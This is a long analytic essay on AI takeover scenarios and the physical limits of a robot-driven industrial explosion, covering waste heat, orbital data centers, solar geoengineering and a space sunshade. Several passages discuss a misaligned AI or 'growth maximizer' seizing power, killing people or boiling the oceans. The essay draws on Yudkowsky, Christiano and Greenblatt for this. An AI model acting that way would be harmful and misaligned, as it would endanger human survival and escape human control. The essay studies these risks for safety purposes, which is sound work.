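Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that defenses rarely arrive before they are needed. He wrote in July 2025 that even after Covid, governments hadn't shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The United States cut off federal funding for that research a year later. This weakens his example but supports his point about speed, since the pandemic had begun more than six years earlier.

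Much of the dispute depends on how far ahead the attacker is. Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lead would be decisive. Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, for a hostile AI as well as for its opponents, so being six months behind may not matter. His argument is more convincing if a takeover requires factories than if it requires only a pathogen. Filters and lamps installed by 2030 would protect people whichever of them is right, but a plan to install them after the attacker appears would work only if Davidson is right.

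Buterin excludes mirror life from the argument. He considers it incapable of a sudden, complete victory and thinks it is clearer how to mount a symmetrical defense against it. He is probably right that it would spread too slowly to kill everyone within hours. But the analysis by Adamala and colleagues gives little support to a symmetrical defense, because a growth maximizer has no crops to lose. The human side's best protection is to prevent anyone from making mirror bacteria. Against a hostile rival, that requires enough power to inspect or shut down its laboratories.

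## A self-replicating robot economy: its heat and the cost of keeping Earth habitable

A growth maximizer could make the Earth unlivable without attacking anyone. All the energy an economy uses eventually becomes waste heat, which the planet has to radiate to space, so a large enough economy would warm the Earth even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Reaching that size would take centuries at today's growth rate, but it could take little more than a decade if robots built more robots and the economy grew as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

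### How robots would build robots

Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs roughly twice as many workers, and it can't manufacture them. Robots able to do all physical work would remove that limit. A single robot probably couldn't build another, but a network of mines, smelters, chip plants and assembly lines could make all its own parts if robots ran it. That network could then build a second one. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that would follow.

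Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group on advanced AI. First, AI directs human workers, as Cotra and Lee also expect. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers and firms would perform closer to the level of today's best and many office workers would move to manual jobs. Next, robots replace the workers. Finally, microscopic machines take over much of the production, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

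They expect the number of robots to double about once a year at the start of the second stage, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturers, who each year produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years. Running them day and night under AI management might cut this to one year.

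The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the next robots lengthens this to between one and two years, and free AI labor in design and management shortens it to about one year.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They base their upper limit on growth rates in biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison makes rapid robot growth seem easier than it would be, because rats eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would have to start from ore. A doubling time of a few weeks is therefore much more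 speculative than one of a year.

### The input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of the second stage from government statistics. If an economy with a single industry has $100 of machines, and they produce $60 of new machines a year after replacing whatever wears out, the stock grows 60 percent a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder did the same calculation for 402 American industries together. He used the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and a method of John von Neumann's that finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

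With the production methods of 2017 and robots in place of workers, the economy would double roughly every year. In Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the doubling time ranges from about 10 to 15 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the doubling time would be just over two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

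The start would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder modeled the transition and found that energy production would be the slowest essential industry to expand. If the economy reinvested half its output and new plants took six months to build, energy production would take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second.

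### Doubts about explosive growth

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than the explosive forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, an earlier report by Davidson, lists the standard objections to such forecasts, including that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside the historical range and that no part of the economy shows any sign of it. Davidson replied that growth has sped up greatly over history, so 120 years of steady growth are weak evidence that it can't speed up again.

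Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do all human work. One response to a Forethought podcast with Binder was that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. This is fair, since the likelihood depends on how good robots become, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. Binder thinks clever control can make up for clumsy hands, and points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. If robots could do only 19 of every 20 tasks, the people they replaced could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

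Chip production is a harder problem for the estimate. A reader of the first part suspected that it would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but admitted not having studied them in detail. The tables measure inputs in dollars, however, so a cheap but irreplaceable input looks unimportant. ASML's chip-printing machines are one such input, and expanding their production may take years at any price. This could delay the explosion or slow its first few doublings, but it is a weaker reason to expect growth to stay slow once robots could build such machines too.

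Another reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. As with chips, governments and the automated companies themselves could buy it instead of human consumers.

### How much heat the Earth can take

Earth receives enough sunlight to power a very large machine economy. The researcher Carl Shulman estimated how large in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. About 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Using 5 to 10 percent of that would give every person a million watts, compared with a few thousand today. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on 100, so if machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share could power 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 robots. Shulman valued that much skilled thinking, at today's wages, at more than $50 billion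 a year per person. In his account, the hardest limit to engineer around is how much heat the planet can shed.

Humanity's 20 trillion watts come to only 0.04 watts for each square meter of the Earth's surface. The planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a simple energy balance to calculate how much extra heat would warm it. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if *Q* is the added heat per square meter and 288 kelvin (15°C) is today's average temperature, the warming is

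288 × [(1 + *Q*/240)^(1/4) − 1]

The table applies this formula to growing energy use, assuming all the new energy comes from sources such as nuclear reactors, which add heat that would not otherwise have been released.

| Energy use | Added heat per square meter | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04 watts | 0.01°C | 0 |
| 100 times today's | 4 watts | 1.2°C | 6.6 |
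| 530 times | 21 watts | 6°C | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 39 watts | 11°C | 10 |
| 4,400 times | 174 watts | 42°C | 12.1 |

A hundredfold rise would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes about 3°C of warming, well above the 1.2°C in the table. The difference arises because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. If these feedbacks amplified the warming from a thousandfold rise by the same factor, it would reach nearly 30°C, though no one can extrapolate that far with much confidence.

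The 6, 12 and 42°C thresholds that Balbi and Lingam use come from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause ecosystems to collapse as extinctions spread from one species to the next. At 12°C, large parts of the world would become so hot and humid that people and most other mammals couldn't get rid of their body heat. At around 42°C, water vapor would rise high enough to escape to space, and the planet would gradually lose its oceans. In an economy that doubled every year, about three years would separate the first threshold from the last.

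*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit at the boiling point of water. By the formula above, reaching it would take about 11,000 times today's energy use. That limit is far too high for people, who would need shelter from the heat several doublings of energy use earlier. But the paper is right that greater efficiency doesn't remove the limit, because a chip that does more work with each joule still turns that joule into heat.

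### When the heat would arrive

If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level after about 7 years and 1,000 times after about 10. If growth started slowly, as in Binder's transition model, and energy use then doubled every year, reaching those levels would take about 11 and 15 years. At the 2 percent annual growth typical of the industrial era, it would take roughly 230 and 350 years.

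Scientists have warned about waste heat since at least the 1960s. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at its current rate, the heat people produce would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun within two hundred years. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, expected waste heat to warm Earth by about 3°C within a few hundred years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculated that using about 22,000 trillion watts would warm Earth by 12°C. People would reach that level by 2370 if energy use grew 2 percent a year, and by about 2120 if it grew 7 percent a year.

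Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, add greenhouse warming to waste heat and set a limit of 7°C for the two combined. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that limit within a few centuries at best, and any further growth would have to happen in space. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after a superintelligence is invented.

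The studies' dates differ mainly because they assume different growth rates and temperature limits. Their estimates of dangerous energy use are broadly similar, but this is partly because they use similar, very simple climate models. One comparison suggests that such models slightly underestimate warming. For a plausible level of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.36°C of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

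Waste heat limits how long explosive growth on Earth could last, but it would endanger people well before it stopped the machines. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that limits like these tighten so quickly that AI can't cause explosive growth. But energy use could double six or seven times from today's level before its waste heat matched the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide, and a growth maximizer wouldn't stop there.

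### Why solar power adds less heat

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power safe for the planet's heat balance because they only redirect energy that is already arriving. This is nearly right, since most of the sunlight that strikes a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel lets some of it do work before it becomes heat somewhere else. Panels add heat only because they are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they absorb light that would otherwise have been reflected to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a panel turning all its light into useful power would add only about 0.3 watts of heat per watt supplied.

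Real solar panels do worse because they can absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a panel turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity and reflects 10 percent, while the bright desert sand beneath it reflects 35 percent. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the panel supplies 20 watts of electricity and absorbs 25 watts that the sand would have reflected, which is 1.25 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15 percent, the extra heat is only 0.25 watts per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it adds about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Fusion plants that boiled water to drive turbines would be similar.

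| Source of one watt of electricity | Heat added |
|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion that drives turbines | 3 watts |
| Power beamed down from space, with 15% lost at the receiver | 1.2 watts |
| Today's solar panels on bright desert | 1.25 watts |
| Today's solar panels on darker ground | 0.25 watts |
| Perfect solar panels | 0.3 watts |

Solar power on the ground adds far less heat than reactors do. Power beamed from space also adds heat, because it brings in sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Ground solar adds less heat than beamed power only if the panels are efficient enough or the ground beneath them is dark enough.

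Space also limits solar power. At the output of typical American solar plants, supplying a hundred times today's energy use would take about 18 billion hectares of panels, more than all the world's ice-free land. A machine economy could float panels on the sea or make them more efficient, but covering the whole planet with even perfect panels would warm it by about 27°C, because they would reflect no sunlight. A human-centered owner who relied on solar power to limit the heat would therefore need a great deal of land and compete with farms for it. Reflecting some sunlight back to space could offset part of the heat.

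### The handicap of clean power

Fossil fuels would matter long before waste heat did. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy that didn't burn them would take closer to two years than one to double, because solar panels, batteries and reactors take more capital to build than gas and coal plants. This could be the largest proportional loss in any of these cases. If a growth maximizer and a human-centered owner started at the same size, and the first doubled every year on coal and gas while the second doubled every two years on clean power, the human-centered owner would be an eighth of its rival's size after six years.

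The handicap probably wouldn't last much longer than that. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and known coal reserves of about a trillion tons would last only six or seven years if consumption doubled annually. Clean power would also get cheaper as factories made more of it, and Binder projects that the gap will narrow.

A human-centered owner in a close race might decide to burn coal too. Burning all known coal reserves would warm the planet by roughly another 1°C, which would do great harm but leave it habitable. The owner would therefore have to choose between a large disadvantage for a few years and damage to people's health, farms and coasts.

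### A billionth of the sunlight

An economy that spread through the Solar System would have vastly more energy than the Earth receives. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' conclusion that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at everything) would therefore have no reason to bother with the Earth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy, or about half a billionth. If that slowed its growth by the same proportion, a rival that started at the same size and left no gap would have to double more than two billion times to become twice as large as the AI.

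Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would give up only a tiny share of the Sun's light by leaving Earth its sunlight, but he denies that this makes people safe. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault could afford to give $77 to any stranger who asked, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Likewise, an AI with no interest in people would do slightly better by taking all the light.

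Trade might not let people buy the sunlight. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't guarantee the weaker side enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay. Similarly, the AI would probably get more from the sunlight than from anything people could make with it.

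An AI satisfied with a few gigawatts might leave the rest of the sunlight alone. But Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more determined AIs, because those solve harder problems and earn more money. If even one AI wanted all the sunlight, restraint by the others wouldn't help unless they stopped it.

These arguments refute the claim that the size of the Solar System protects people by itself. They don't show that an AI would care too little about people to spend half a billionth of its income keeping them alive. Yudkowsky thinks such indifference is likely, for other reasons, but accepts that an AI that did care could keep everyone's body running on 800 billion watts.

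### A month's delay

Christiano considers the pollution and heat of rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by more like a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and would reduce the resources the AI could ultimately reach by less than a billionth.

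The loss from delay is so small because the resources include distant galaxies. The universe is expanding, so each year a few more of them move out of reach forever. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this loss at about one part in five billion a year, or about one part in 60 billion for a month's delay.

Christiano and Greenblatt both conclude that a very slight concern for people would be enough to make an AI wait. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on gods they don't believe in. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI would have some small reason to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because others would pay it to. One reader put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

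An AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare the Earth. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, which would take fewer resources than sparing the planet, and that keeping them only as brain emulations would take fewer still. Slight concern would also not protect people from an AI that killed them to seize or hold power. Greenblatt therefore still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent.

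The one-month figure is a guess that neither man derives from a model of industry. A better estimate would compare when machines could grow as fast in space as on Earth with when industry on Earth would reach a dangerous level of heat. The delay might be very short if mines and factories in space were ready by then, but a month would be far too low if they were ten years behind.

### When a rival doesn't wait

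The loss of a billionth applies to an AI that has already won. An AI or a human-centered owner with a rival of similar size could lose much more, because what matters then is its size relative to the rival's. Christiano and Greenblatt both make an exception for this case. By the formula for losses from delay, 2^(−d/D), the loss depends on how many doublings fit into the delay.

| Doubling time | Size relative to rival after a one-day delay | After one month | After one year |
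|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1 year | 99.8% | 94% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 98% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 1 week | 91% | 5% | almost nothing |

At Binder's yearly doubling, an owner that spared the Earth for a month would still have 94 percent of its rival's size. If the doubling time were a week, it would have only 5 percent. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world* suggests that having twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, so even a fall to 61 percent might be dangerous.

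The bottom rows may be too pessimistic, because the delay could shrink along with the doubling time. Machines that could copy themselves in a week could probably also move into space sooner. Christiano thought the delay would be hours or days if AI progressed as abruptly as Yudkowsky expects. Even at weekly doubling, an owner that pauses for one day loses 9 percent of its relative size.

A rival that stays on Earth can also gain only a limited advantage. Suppose a human-centered owner stops at 100 times today's energy use and can't yet expand in space, while a growth maximizer continues to about 11,000 times, when the oceans are close to boiling. The growth maximizer ends up about 110 times as large. That advantage would be decisive in a war, but reaching it takes nearly seven doublings, during which the human-centered owner could still try to stop the growth maximizer.

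Stopping it would be necessary in any case, because a rival's heat warms everyone. An owner that limits its own energy use bears the whole burden of restraint, and the climate is still ruined if the rival continues. If both waited a month, neither would fall behind the other, and each would lose about one part in 60 billion. Satellites could check such an agreement fairly easily, since an industry large enough to warm the planet would glow in the infrared.

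Binder doubts that governments could hold back an industrial explosion for long. If one American state banned the robots, their owners would move them to another, and a country that refused them would soon face a much larger rival. If production doubled every year, a rival with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. But an agreement to limit heat would restrict countries much less than a ban, because they could keep growing up to the limit and then grow in space. Agreement would be hardest to reach if production doubled in weeks, because diplomats would have less time to negotiate than they usually need to arrange a summit.

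### Moving industry into orbit

A data center in orbit runs on sunlight that would mostly have missed the Earth, and it radiates its heat directly to space. Only its results have to reach Earth, and they can be transmitted as data. Shulman sees little reason to keep computer chips on Earth once the planet gets crowded, and estimates that the rest of the Solar System offers about 2 billion times as much energy as Earth does.

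Cooling is harder in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A panel at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square meter from each side, so a one-gigawatt data center would need about 0.8 square kilometers of two-sided radiators, and more if sunlight also warmed them. Zhu and Zhu expect several square kilometers. The radiators would be huge by present standards, but the data center's solar panels would be even larger.

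On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The satellites in the planned network, called Starmind, would be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometers up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The first are due by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*).

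Companies have begun to order hardware for computing in space. EconoTimes reported that SpaceX wants 6,000 racks of computers for 2027 and plans one gigawatt in space (*SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027*). On December 1, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). This version, Kyber Galaxy, will go into the Starmind satellites, though other spacecraft could use it too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket to launch its own satellites for Project Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

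In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches of its Starship rocket annually, but regulators have cleared about 145 a year, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a competitor that opposed the license, but the gap in launches is public record.

Orbital data centers are far from relieving the Earth of much heat. If each launch carried 100 tons and each ton of satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, 145 launches a year would add about 1.5 gigawatts annually, less than a hundredth of one percent of humanity's energy use. The rockets' own heat is a minor problem. Zhu and Zhu point out that a data center must run in orbit long enough to make up for the heat of its launch, which would take about two months. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane, which releases as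 much heat as its 10 megawatts of satellites would in that time.

Satellites that burn up at the end of their lives may do more harm. If 14,500 tons of satellites fell back each year and left as much aluminum oxide per ton as those Ferreira and colleagues studied, they would produce about 1,700 tons of particles a year, nearly five times the amount expected from the large networks already planned. Moving computing into orbit to keep the Earth cool could damage the ozone layer, unless the owner pushed old satellites into higher orbits or recycled them in space.

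Heavy industry will be much harder to move off Earth than computing. In Binder's model, a fast-growing economy consists mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction, whose products can't be sent back to Earth as data. Moving these industries would require mines and smelters on the Moon or the asteroids, and nobody has built even a small one. Robots able to build a whole industry on Earth could presumably learn to build one there, and the economy could then grow in space without making Earth uninhabitable. A human-centered owner therefore has a strong reason to start work on off-world mines early, because having them ready a year sooner means a year less of delay once Earth reaches its heat limit.

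## Solar geoengineering: cooling the planet cheaply

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space, which a thin layer of particles high in the atmosphere could do. Scientists have studied it mainly as a response to greenhouse warming, but it would also counteract warming from the waste heat of a machine economy. It is so cheap that an owner might hope to keep expanding that economy without making the Earth too hot for people.

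### How the particles cool the Earth

The leading method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft carry sulfur about 20 kilometers up and release it as sulfur dioxide. Over several weeks, the gas turns into droplets of sulfuric acid less than a micrometer across. Winds spread the droplets around the world, and they reflect some sunlight.

Near the ground, rain would wash the droplets out within days or weeks. The stratosphere is too dry for that, so they last one to two years there, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, a guide from the sunlight-reflection website SRM360. Then they sink, and aircraft would have to replace them. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 12 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, a fraction of what industry already emits near the ground. To do this, the droplets would have to cancel about 1.25 watts of heat per square meter, or half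 a percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The best evidence comes from the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which put about 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the following year before warming again. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* says volcanic cooling inspired the method. A single eruption cools the planet less than aircraft would by delivering the same amount of sulfur every year, because the eruption's droplets disappear before the oceans have fully cooled.

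Pinatubo is weaker evidence about a program that runs for decades, because new droplets would collide with old ones and grow. Larger droplets reflect less light per ton and fall sooner. Researchers still disagree by a factor of two about basic aerosol physics, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with Dakota Gruener of the research organization Reflective.

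### What the aircraft would cost

Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner made the best-known engineering estimate in 2018. They learned from aircraft makers that the modified business jets in earlier proposals can't fly above about 16 kilometers, so they designed a new tanker with four engines and about twice the wing area of an airliner of its weight. It would carry 25 tons of molten sulfur and burn it on board. This halves the load compared with carrying sulfur dioxide, because half the weight of sulfur dioxide is oxygen, which the plane can take from the air.

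The program would start with 8 aircraft and grow to 95 by its fifteenth year, when it would cool the planet by 0.3°C. Delivering a ton of sulfur dioxide by aircraft would cost about $1,400. Balloons would cost roughly 28 times as much, and rockets at least 50 times as much. The program would average $2.25 billion a year, after about $3.6 billion of spending before the first flight.

Later estimates for larger programs are higher. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) puts the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Physics World gives a figure of $43 billion a year for keeping the planet 1°C cooler with the 2018 design.

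| Estimate | Cost per year for 1°C of cooling | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Wagner, scaled up from the fifteenth year | $14 billion | 0.01% |
| Smith | $18 billion | 0.02% |
| Physics World | $43 billion | 0.04% |

Even the highest figure is about an eighth of the per-person cost of doubling the fresh air supply in one building.

Almost anyone can afford a small release of sulfur dioxide, but it would barely cool the planet. SRM360 estimates that a stunt using a modified business jet to release five tons of the gas would cost about $30 million. The American start-up Make Sunsets sends up sulfur dioxide in weather balloons and planned to charge $10 a gram, according to Prospect. At that price, cooling the planet by 1°C would cost $120 trillion a year, the world's entire output.

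For this reason Smith thinks a program large enough to matter is beyond individuals and small states. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. In a *New Scientist* poll described by HeraldNet, however, more than half of the researchers expected a "rogue actor" to start using the technology. These views are partly compatible, because the poll's rogue actors included countries acting alone, and a large country could certainly pay for such a program.

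### What the price leaves out

The cost estimates cover planes, fuel and sulfur, but not the harm the particles might do. Sunlight drives evaporation, so reflecting it reduces rainfall as well as temperature. Rainfall over land dropped after the Pinatubo eruption. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, that climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier. The effect on rainfall also depends on where the particles go. Modified airliners could reach the low stratosphere over the Arctic, but a large program confined to one hemisphere would shift the tropical rains that billions of people depend on for food.

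Sulfate droplets also help chlorine destroy ozone, and they eventually fall into the air people breathe. Sebastian Eastham and colleagues (2018) estimated that 1°C of cooling would cause about 26,000 early deaths a year through air pollution and changes in ultraviolet radiation, with a range from 30,000 deaths avoided to 79,000 caused. If each death is valued at $10 million, the central estimate comes to $260 billion a year, far more than the cost of the aircraft. But cooling would also prevent deaths from heat, and Anthony Harding and colleagues (2024) estimated that it would save about 13 times as many lives as the particles would take.

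The cooling would not stop carbon dioxide from dissolving in the oceans and making them more acidic. Acidification harms corals and shellfish even in cool water, so an owner who relied on particles alone would still lose some of the fisheries that feed people.

Governments would also have to agree on a temperature. Suppose one country wants no cooling, another wants 0.5°C and a third wants 1.5°C, and each can afford the aircraft. The first two can't remove particles from the sky, so the planet cools by 1.5°C. Economists call this the "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling decides for everyone. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, a 2026 guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists compensation for harm among the unanswered questions.

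In practice, few countries could cool the planet on their own. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a program that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. They judged that ten states have the technical ability to run it, but that only the United States and China could overcome other countries' opposition.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three simulated crises in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that the players never agreed on rules for aerosol injection. Players representing states cared more about sovereignty and rivalry than about the climate, and used the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A two-day game is limited evidence about real diplomacy,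 but Lazard counts two proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, and neither passed.

### Rapid warming after a stop

If a program stopped, the particles would fall out within a few years, but the carbon dioxide would remain. The planet would then go through decades of postponed warming in a short time, which researchers call "termination shock". CleanTechnica (2026) warns that a program would have to continue for a century or more to avoid it.

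Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira (2007) simulated a sudden stop to solar geoengineering and found that the planet could warm up to 20 times as fast as it was warming then, or roughly 4°C a decade instead of about 0.2°C. Andy Jones and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year while dimmed sunlight held the temperature steady. When the dimming stopped after 50 years, all 11 models showed rapid warming. Farmers and wild species would have much less time to adapt to such warming than to ordinary climate change.

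The size of the shock depends on how much warming the program was offsetting. Stopping a program that offset 0.3°C would do little harm, and a government could avoid the shock from ending a larger one by phasing it out over several decades.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine (2018) argued that even a sudden stop is less likely to cause a shock than people assume, because someone could restart the program in time. If the particles last a year on average, 78 percent remain in the air after three months and 37 percent after a year. Countries with spare aircraft could restore the layer before most of the warming arrived. Parker and Irvine concluded that with backup equipment and the agreement of a few powerful countries, a program should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes.

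At the payload Smith and Wagner assumed, 1°C of cooling takes about 380 aircraft. A complete backup fleet would be affordable: at about $100 million a plane, it would have a one-time cost of $38 billion, or about two years of the program's running costs. But if a war or an economic collapse destroyed the countries running the program, the spare planes would be little use without crews, fuel and airfields.

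### Companies, experiments and bans

Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell the technology to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Two of its three founders formerly worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. The particles contain a food additive and the mineral that hardens eggshells (Kalaycı, 2026, *Şirket, Dünyayı Soğutma Planını Açıkladı*). They might damage ozone less than sulfuric acid does, but no volcanic eruption has shown how they behave on a planetary scale.

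Prospect reported that in late 2025 Stardust planned to begin controlled outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. The company says it is doing research, not deployment. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, objects that deployment would create winners and losers and risk termination shock. On December 3, 2026, a Stardust founder and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools any decision would need. Better measurement would be useful whatever governments decide, but Stardust has a commercial interest in making this argument because it sells particles.

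Britain's £56.8 million ARIA program is the largest publicly funded effort described here. It includes a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers can't answer with models. Harvard gave up a proposed stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of controversy.

Many U.S. state legislators want to stop solar geoengineering work. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have bans. In the 2026 sessions, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills, but only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). The federation opposes the bans and blames them on confusion with the "chemtrail" theory that aircraft secretly spray the public. A new Louisiana law, in force since August 1, forbids releasing chemicals by burning fuel with the express purpose of affecting temperature (Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026)).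 Alaska is moving away from bans and toward permits, according to the federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

Elsewhere, solar geoengineering is becoming more respectable. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026). Policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology in private, according to two former officials cited in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026). But no government has decided to use it, and Gruener writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Gruener's organization has published a plan of 45 research activities to find out.

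### A sunshade in space

A shade between the Earth and the Sun could cool the planet without adding anything to the atmosphere. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed placing one about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, near a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Sun lets an object orbit the Sun in step with the Earth. The shade would be a cloud of trillions of transparent discs, each less than a meter across and weighing about a gram, that bend sunlight away from the Earth. Each disc would steer using the pressure of sunlight.

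Angel's cloud would block 1.8 percent of sunlight, or about 4.3 watts for each square meter of the Earth's surface, enough to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. It would weigh about 20 million tons and last about 50 years. Angel estimated that building it would take about 25 years and a few trillion dollars. Spread over its lifetime, a cost of $4 trillion would be $80 billion a year, about the same as for aerosols with the same effect.

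The estimate assumes that electromagnetic launchers, which don't exist, could launch material for $50 a kilogram. At $1,500 a kilogram, closer to what launches to low orbit on large rockets have cost, the launches alone would cost $30 trillion. Rockets carrying 100 tons each would need 200,000 flights, and more to take the discs so far from Earth. At the 145 Starship launches a year that American regulators have cleared, 200,000 flights would take more than 1,300 years.

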